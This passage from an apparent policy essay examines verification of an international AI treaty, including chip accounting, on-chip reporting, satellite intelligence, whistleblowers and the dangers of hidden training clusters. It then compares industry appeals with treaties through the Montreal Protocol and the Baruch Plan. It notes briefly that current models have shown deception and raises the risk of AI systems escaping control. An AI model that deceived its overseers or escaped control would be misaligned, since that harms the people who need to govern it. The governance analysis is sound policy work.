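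**Chip accounting** compares manufacturers' sales records with the register of chips each state declares. It is practical because few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

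Older chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Finding 99% of the world's chips would therefore not be enough if the other 1% were in one building.

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre fairly easily, but finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One approach is to allow only slow connections between the chips. Chips training a large model together must exchange far more data than chips answering customers' questions, so the data centre can still run models but can hardly train them. In another approach, the operator records all the work its chips do, and inspectors repeat a random sample on equipment they trust. If 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance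 of finding at least one, provided that repeating the work reliably exposes a false record.

Research on these methods is at an early stage. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres without exposing what is on the chips. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and invites specialists to point out its mistakes. He also thinks the field has too few people and no shared plan. MIRI's 2026 publications include a July study of limits on chip connections and another study on whether covert training spread over many sites could defeat a pause.

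Military sites are the most sensitive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests building AI data centres away from military installations, so that inspectors can examine one without seeing the other. This would help with new buildings but not with an intelligence agency's existing computers. The draft treaty allows for less physical access at such sites, with more automated checks instead, but other states may suspect that a secret project would be located there.

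**On-chip reporting** could spare operators many inspection visits. A chip might report its location, record what kind of work it does, or stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence. But current chips lack secure versions of these features, and their owners could refuse a software update that added them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Manufacturers would then need time to build them into new chips. Governments might also object to a chip that a rival could switch off in a crisis.

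**Intelligence agencies** can look for undeclared sites. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 need 70 megawatts, plus power for cooling. Satellites can see the power lines and the heat. But 16 chips need only 11 kilowatts, which is easy to overlook. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, notes that intelligence may work even if the suspected state does not cooperate, and that weaker states could rely on stronger ones. The weaker states would then have to trust evidence that the stronger state may not want to show them in full. In February 2003 the United States presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council, and much of it turned out to be wrong.

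**Whistleblowers** can reveal violations that satellites can't detect, such as a prohibited research project that uses very little hardware. The draft would protect them from retaliation, cancel secrecy agreements that stop them from reporting, and offer them and their families asylum. The chance of a leak rises quickly with the size of a project. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 87% for a project with 200 people and 18% for one with 20. The real chances are probably lower in a state that punishes informants' relatives.

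Inspectors could also interview researchers. Baker and colleagues accept that researchers could agree on a false story, but think the researchers might struggle to tell it convincingly. Limiting interviews to an agreed list of narrow questions would help protect other secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowing to be critical if states need verification soon, because neither requires new technology.

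The methods work best together, because one may detect a project that another misses. A secret data centre with 10,000 chips would have to go unnoticed in sales records and satellite images, and its engineers would have to keep quiet. A handful of researchers with a new idea and a few dozen chips might escape detection by all of these methods, which is why the draft depends so heavily on algorithms not improving much. The chance of detection needed also depends on what a cheat could gain. In the earlier game between two racing states, a one-in-three chance could be enough, but only if the other side had time to respond.

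### Prohibition or pacing

A month before MIRI published its draft, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, launched a Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories wanted a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. More than 700 people had signed by the launch on 22 October 2025, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported over 50,000 signatures.

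The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Like the 2023 statement on extinction, the text is short enough for people with very different views to sign. It is an appeal that sets no limit on computing and provides for no inspectors or penalties. Scher and colleagues present their draft as one way to put such a prohibition into practice, but a signatory could still reject the draft, for example because they want companies to keep improving their models until the models are much closer to superintelligence.

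The executives' plans for pacing differ from the draft in length as well as strictness. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, while the draft would last until alignment researchers had a many-year record of success and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse and concentrated power. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They are also sceptical of using AI to speed up alignment research, because an AI capable enough to solve the problem may not be safe.

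Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was that the models were too primitive to teach researchers much about alignment. That objection is weaker against a halt now, because existing models have shown the deception and unwanted attacks that researchers need to study. But if a superintelligence would fail in ways that no current model does, decades of work on current models might still miss the problem. Pacing would let researchers see some of those failures earlier, but only by creating the systems that produce them.

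A halt may also be easier to verify than a slowdown. Under a halt, inspectors could fit slow connections throughout a data centre and treat any sign of large-scale training as a breach. Under a slowdown, the data centre would need fast connections for its permitted training, and inspectors would have to measure how much training it did. Developers would also keep making models more capable, so inspectors would have to monitor more and more of what those models did. But states would have less to gain by cheating on a slowdown, and they might agree to one sooner.

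The draft describes roughly the kind of verifiable global freeze that Amodei said in December he would support, but the draft's ceiling is well below the present frontier. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt it in one step. They suggest that the US and China first jointly promise not to use AI to attack infrastructure such as power grids, then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of large training runs. The two governments would negotiate limits and test the inspections only after that. The US–China incident channel would belong to the second stage, but neither government has promised to announce its training runs.

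### The case against the draft

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might expose secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Developers could keep selling access to existing models but could never replace them with general-purpose models trained on a larger scale. If inspectors could not verify how a data centre used its AI chips, its owner would have to switch the chips off. Verification is still immature, so many data centres could have to do this in the first years.

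The rest of the world would lose the benefits that better AI might have brought. The exceptions for medicine and other specific uses would preserve some of them, but not those that depend on more capable general-purpose models. A rough calculation shows how the case for a halt depends on its length and on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million preventable deaths. Scher and colleagues often use a 10% chance of extinction as an example. A halt that removed this risk would save, on average, 800 million of the 8 billion people now alive, which is as many as would die from 133 years of delay. If it reduced the risk by only one percentage point, 13 years of delay would cancel the gain. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a halt, but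 doubts about whether the agreement would work weaken it.

To enforce the research restrictions, governments would also have to keep track of where AI researchers work, question them about their projects and punish those who pursued prohibited ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, but roughly 70,000 people attend the top conferences, and millions know the basics. In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching such research might violate the constitutional right to free speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government can treat privately created nuclear secrets as classified from the moment someone thinks of them. A case in 1979 might have tested this, but the government dropped it.

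Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is the greater danger to freedom, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. If a private company builds it, they expect between one and ten people to control it. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near. If it is many decades away, people would live under the surveillance for decades before it protected them, and an authoritarian government could use the same powers against its critics.

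Secret projects are the hardest problem. Under a halt, even a slow hidden project could eventually take the lead. Larger projects are easier to detect, which limits how fast a project can move without being found. With present methods, 1,000 hidden H100s would need about eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while 10,000 would need less than ten months. Scher and colleagues think a cluster of 10,000 is about the smallest that intelligence agencies can probably find.

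A state could also break the agreement openly. Because the draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using AI, a government that expelled the inspectors could start a large training run within days. Destroying the chips would lengthen that time to years, perhaps a decade or more if the chip factories were destroyed too, but it would end most current uses of AI. The draft omits a compromise that Scher and colleagues mention, in which the United States and China would each hold a switch that could permanently disable the other's clusters.

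## How the appeals and the agreements compare

By early December 2026, no government had adopted the draft treaty on superintelligence or anything like it. The table compares each of the executives' six main requests with the closest thing governments or companies had agreed to.

| Request | Closest existing instrument | Legal form | Are the US and China both in it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
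| Common testing standards | The Paris Call's promise to build a common framework for evaluating models | Declaration | Neither | The standards themselves |
| Incident reporting | The US–China incident channel | Matching government statements, not a treaty | Both | A definition, a deadline, and a duty on companies to tell their own government |
| Outside evaluators | The outside audit in the White House accord | Voluntary commitment | US only | Rules on who may audit, with what access, and what they must publish |
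| Verification between states | A mention of verification in the Paris Call | Declaration | Neither | Agreed methods, and a limit to verify |
| Limits on the pace of development | Single companies' promises, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary commitment | Neither | A limit that competitors share |
| An international agency | The September call to "explore" an institution | Declaration | Neither | The agency and its powers |

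### Why incident reporting came first

Incident reporting is the only request on which the United States and China have reached any bilateral agreement. Neither government gave up chips, models or secrets to announce the reporting channel. Limits on development would require the largest concessions, and no government has accepted any.

The light burden on governments can't be the whole explanation, because common tests would also demand little of them. The difference may be that two governments can announce a channel before deciding what to send through it, but they can't have a testing standard until somebody writes the test. If so, the hard part of incident reporting is still to come, since a duty such as reporting every escaped agent within a day would place a real burden on both governments.

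The executives may not deserve much credit for the channel either. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials on 20 September, three days before Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for better incident reporting. The executives' earlier warnings could have influenced Bessent, but so could the attack on Hugging Face.

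None of the six instruments is binding. The EU's AI Act is binding, but the EU adopted it alone, and the Council of Europe's convention is not yet in force.

The less demanding requests are still worth granting, because the more demanding ones depend on them. Governments can't limit a model's abilities without an agreed way to measure them, and they can't check each other's companies if no outsider has access. But governments can grant the less demanding requests and go no further. Days after agreeing to the incident channel, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

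The November meeting in Shenzhen was just as ambiguous. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, though neither government appears to have published any. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into what it meant. The same day, he repeated his opposition to global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

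### Appeals, promises and treaties side by side

| | Executives' appeals | Declarations and voluntary commitments | Treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | One company or a few people | Governments, companies or both | States and international organisations |
| Audience | Governments, but also staff, customers, investors and competitors | The other signatories and the public | The other parties, and sometimes a court |
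| Obligation | None | Political or moral | Legal, once in force |
| Precision | Anything from a slogan to a number | Usually low | Low in the AI convention, high in some others |
| Verification | None | Outsiders check whatever is public | Inspections or reports, if the parties agree to them |
| Consequences of breach | There is nothing to breach | Criticism, and lawsuits if a company deceived someone | Legal claims, countermeasures, sometimes sanctions |
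| Withdrawal | Stop asking | Announce it, or let the promise lapse | Usually formal notice and a waiting period |

An appeal often has several audiences. Altman told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". According to ABC News, Amodei told it that managing the risks was bigger than any one company, but also that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing them. That second remark could interest customers or recruits at least as much as ambassadors. This is a reason to judge a company by what it does afterwards, though it doesn't make the appeal insincere.

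Appeals can be more precise than agreements because the people who make them don't have to carry them out. Altman and Brockman could use a blog post to propose a unit for measuring superintelligence, whereas the governments that met in Seoul in 2024 had to agree on risk thresholds and never produced any.

An appeal is also the easiest of the three to abandon. In 2023 OpenAI asked for an international inspectorate, and by September 2026 its formal requests were for compatible standards. It did not need permission for the change or have to announce it. A party to the Council of Europe's convention would have to give notice and wait a few months to withdraw. A treaty that is this easy to leave may constrain a government no more than a popular promise would.

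### Texts that companies and governments both signed

The Paris Call and the White House accord are hard to classify as either appeals or agreements. Companies and governments signed both, and some signatories had been making appeals a few weeks earlier. Amodei asked for outside evaluators on 12 September and promised outside audits in the accord on 29 September. He also called the accord only "a start", and this was in effect a new appeal.

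The accord's suggestion that laws "may make sense" later is close to a request. Governments also make appeals. The September call for control of frontier AI came from heads of state and government, and much of it asks other UN members to act.

So these texts are better classified by the obligations they create than by who wrote them. Neither the accord nor the Paris Call legally binds any of its signatories. A company can turn its own appeal into a promise within days, as Anthropic did with embedded evaluators, but only a state can make that promise law for the company's competitors.

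### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Companies have sometimes helped bring about a treaty that restricted them. The best-known case concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

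DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It disputed the theory, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. After the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against further limits and cut back its research on substitutes.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Meanwhile, an environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had to decide by a fixed date whether to regulate CFCs further. American producers now faced national limits that would not apply to their competitors in Europe and Japan. In September 1986 the industry alliance announced its support for international limits, and DuPont soon did the same.

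The industry wanted a cap on the growth of CFC production. The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987, went much further. It froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries that used little got ten extra years. The protocol defines consumption with a formula:

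consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose that in 1986 a country made 100,000 tonnes, imported 10,000 and exported 30,000. Its consumption was 80,000 tonnes, so its limit would start there and fall to 64,000, then 40,000. The protocol weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone. A tonne of CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11. Because the limit applies to the weighted total, countries could begin with the uses that were cheapest to replace.

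Other clauses dealt with countries that might stay out or change their minds:

- **Entry into force.** At least eleven states had to ratify, and together they had to account for two thirds of world consumption in 1986. The protocol could not take effect among minor users alone, as the Council of Europe's AI convention could.
- **Trade.** Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year, and later to restrict imports of products containing them. A country that stayed out to make cheap refrigerators would lose many of its customers.
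- **Adjustment.** A two-thirds majority, if it also represented at least half of the parties' consumption, could tighten the limits for everyone without a new round of ratification.

The protocol entered into force in January 1989. The following year the parties agreed that developed countries would phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. China and India, which had refused to join in 1987, joined in 1991 and 1992, after richer countries had created a fund to help pay for the change.

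#### How much did substitutes and profit matter?

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont supported regulation partly because it expected to gain. CFCs were cheap and earned little profit. Substitutes would cost several times as much, and few companies had the research laboratories to develop them. But customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed a law to create the market.

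Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, emphasised scientific evidence and diplomacy instead. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), he wrote that governments concluded the treaty before substitutes were ready, expecting firm limits to make companies invent them. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives much of the credit for the later, deeper cuts to expert panels, in which engineers from industry worked out how quickly each use of the chemicals could end.

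Events in early 1988 suggest that commercial interest explains only part of DuPont's behaviour. Three US senators reminded the company of its 1975 promise and asked it to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. A company with a profitable substitute ready would have had little reason to write that letter. Eleven days later, an international panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and later that month DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

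The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 followed a similar pattern. The main US chemical industry association helped negotiators design factory inspections that would protect trade secrets. It then lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, partly because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. American chemical companies such as DuPont had something to lose if international rules did not cover everyone or if their own government stayed out.

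### The Baruch Plan

The 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control also had some business support. The US State Department asked five consultants for a plan. One was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and three were executives from General Electric, Monsanto and a telephone company.

The consultants concluded that inspections alone would fail because the same plants can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess the owner's intent. They proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any national uranium plant would then be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. A shared AI laboratory of the kind Hassabis has suggested would have the same advantage.

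Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN in June 1946, adding punishments that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban first and all existing bombs destroyed within three months. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

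Some historians blame the plan's failure on Baruch's terms, which required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs. Others doubt that better terms would have helped. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway describes how Stalin launched an all-out bomb project in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Both explanations could be true, because the terms were unattractive to a country that was behind, and the Soviet Union already had a way to catch up.

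The dispute over the order of concessions is likely to recur with AI. Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip export controls during the talks. If it did, a Chinese negotiator could object, as Gromyko did, that the side that is behind would have to accept inspections before gaining equality, which it might never get.

### Which of these conditions AI shares

AI has several of the features that helped the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The leading companies want common rules, partly so that their competitors can't undercut them. A few manufacturers supply almost all of the advanced chips, much as a small number of chemical companies made the CFCs. Parties to an AI treaty could also refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out, as the draft superintelligence treaty proposes. The attack on Hugging Face gave governments a visible warning, though a much less damaging one than the Antarctic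 ozone hole.

But AI developers have no substitute to sell. The nearest equivalent would be a powerful model that its maker could prove was under control. A company with such a model would gain from a law requiring that proof, and would lobby for the law as DuPont eventually lobbied for limits on CFCs. Nobody can yet provide that proof, so a strict limit would leave every developer with less to sell.

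AI developers also have more at stake than DuPont did. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, while AI models are nearly the whole business of Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf notes that Anthropic, as it prepared to sell shares, was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. An executive who asks for limits on the company's main product is taking a bigger risk than DuPont's managers did, which makes the request somewhat more credible. That risk also gives the company a stronger reason to back out if the limits hurt its business.

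A more serious difference is how the US government sees its own interests. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) discusses EPA estimates that cutting CFCs under the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Had the country made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. The United States therefore had good reason to act whatever other countries did. The Trump administration is in a much harder position because it sees AI as a race that the country would lose by slowing down alone. No estimate of the risk of losing control of AI is nearly as widely accepted as the EPA's figures were.

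In 1987 China used so few CFCs that the Montreal Protocol could begin without it and use funding to bring it in later. A limit on frontier AI that began without China today would leave out some of the leading developers, and China would probably want chips more than money in return for joining.

Ozone loss builds up over decades, so governments could start with a 50% cut, learn from it, and tighten the limits before the worst damage occurred. An AI agreement could include the same kind of adjustment clause, and would need one because algorithms keep improving. But if the danger is a single system that escapes permanently, parties to a weak first treaty might not get the chance to strengthen it.

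In 1986 DuPont and the US government both came to support international limits on CFCs, and the government wanted stricter limits. Forty years later, AI executives are asking for more than their government will accept. A federal law on frontier AI could narrow that gap, because American developers would then want their government to press China to accept equal limits. The threat of EPA rules led DuPont to support international limits in much the same way.
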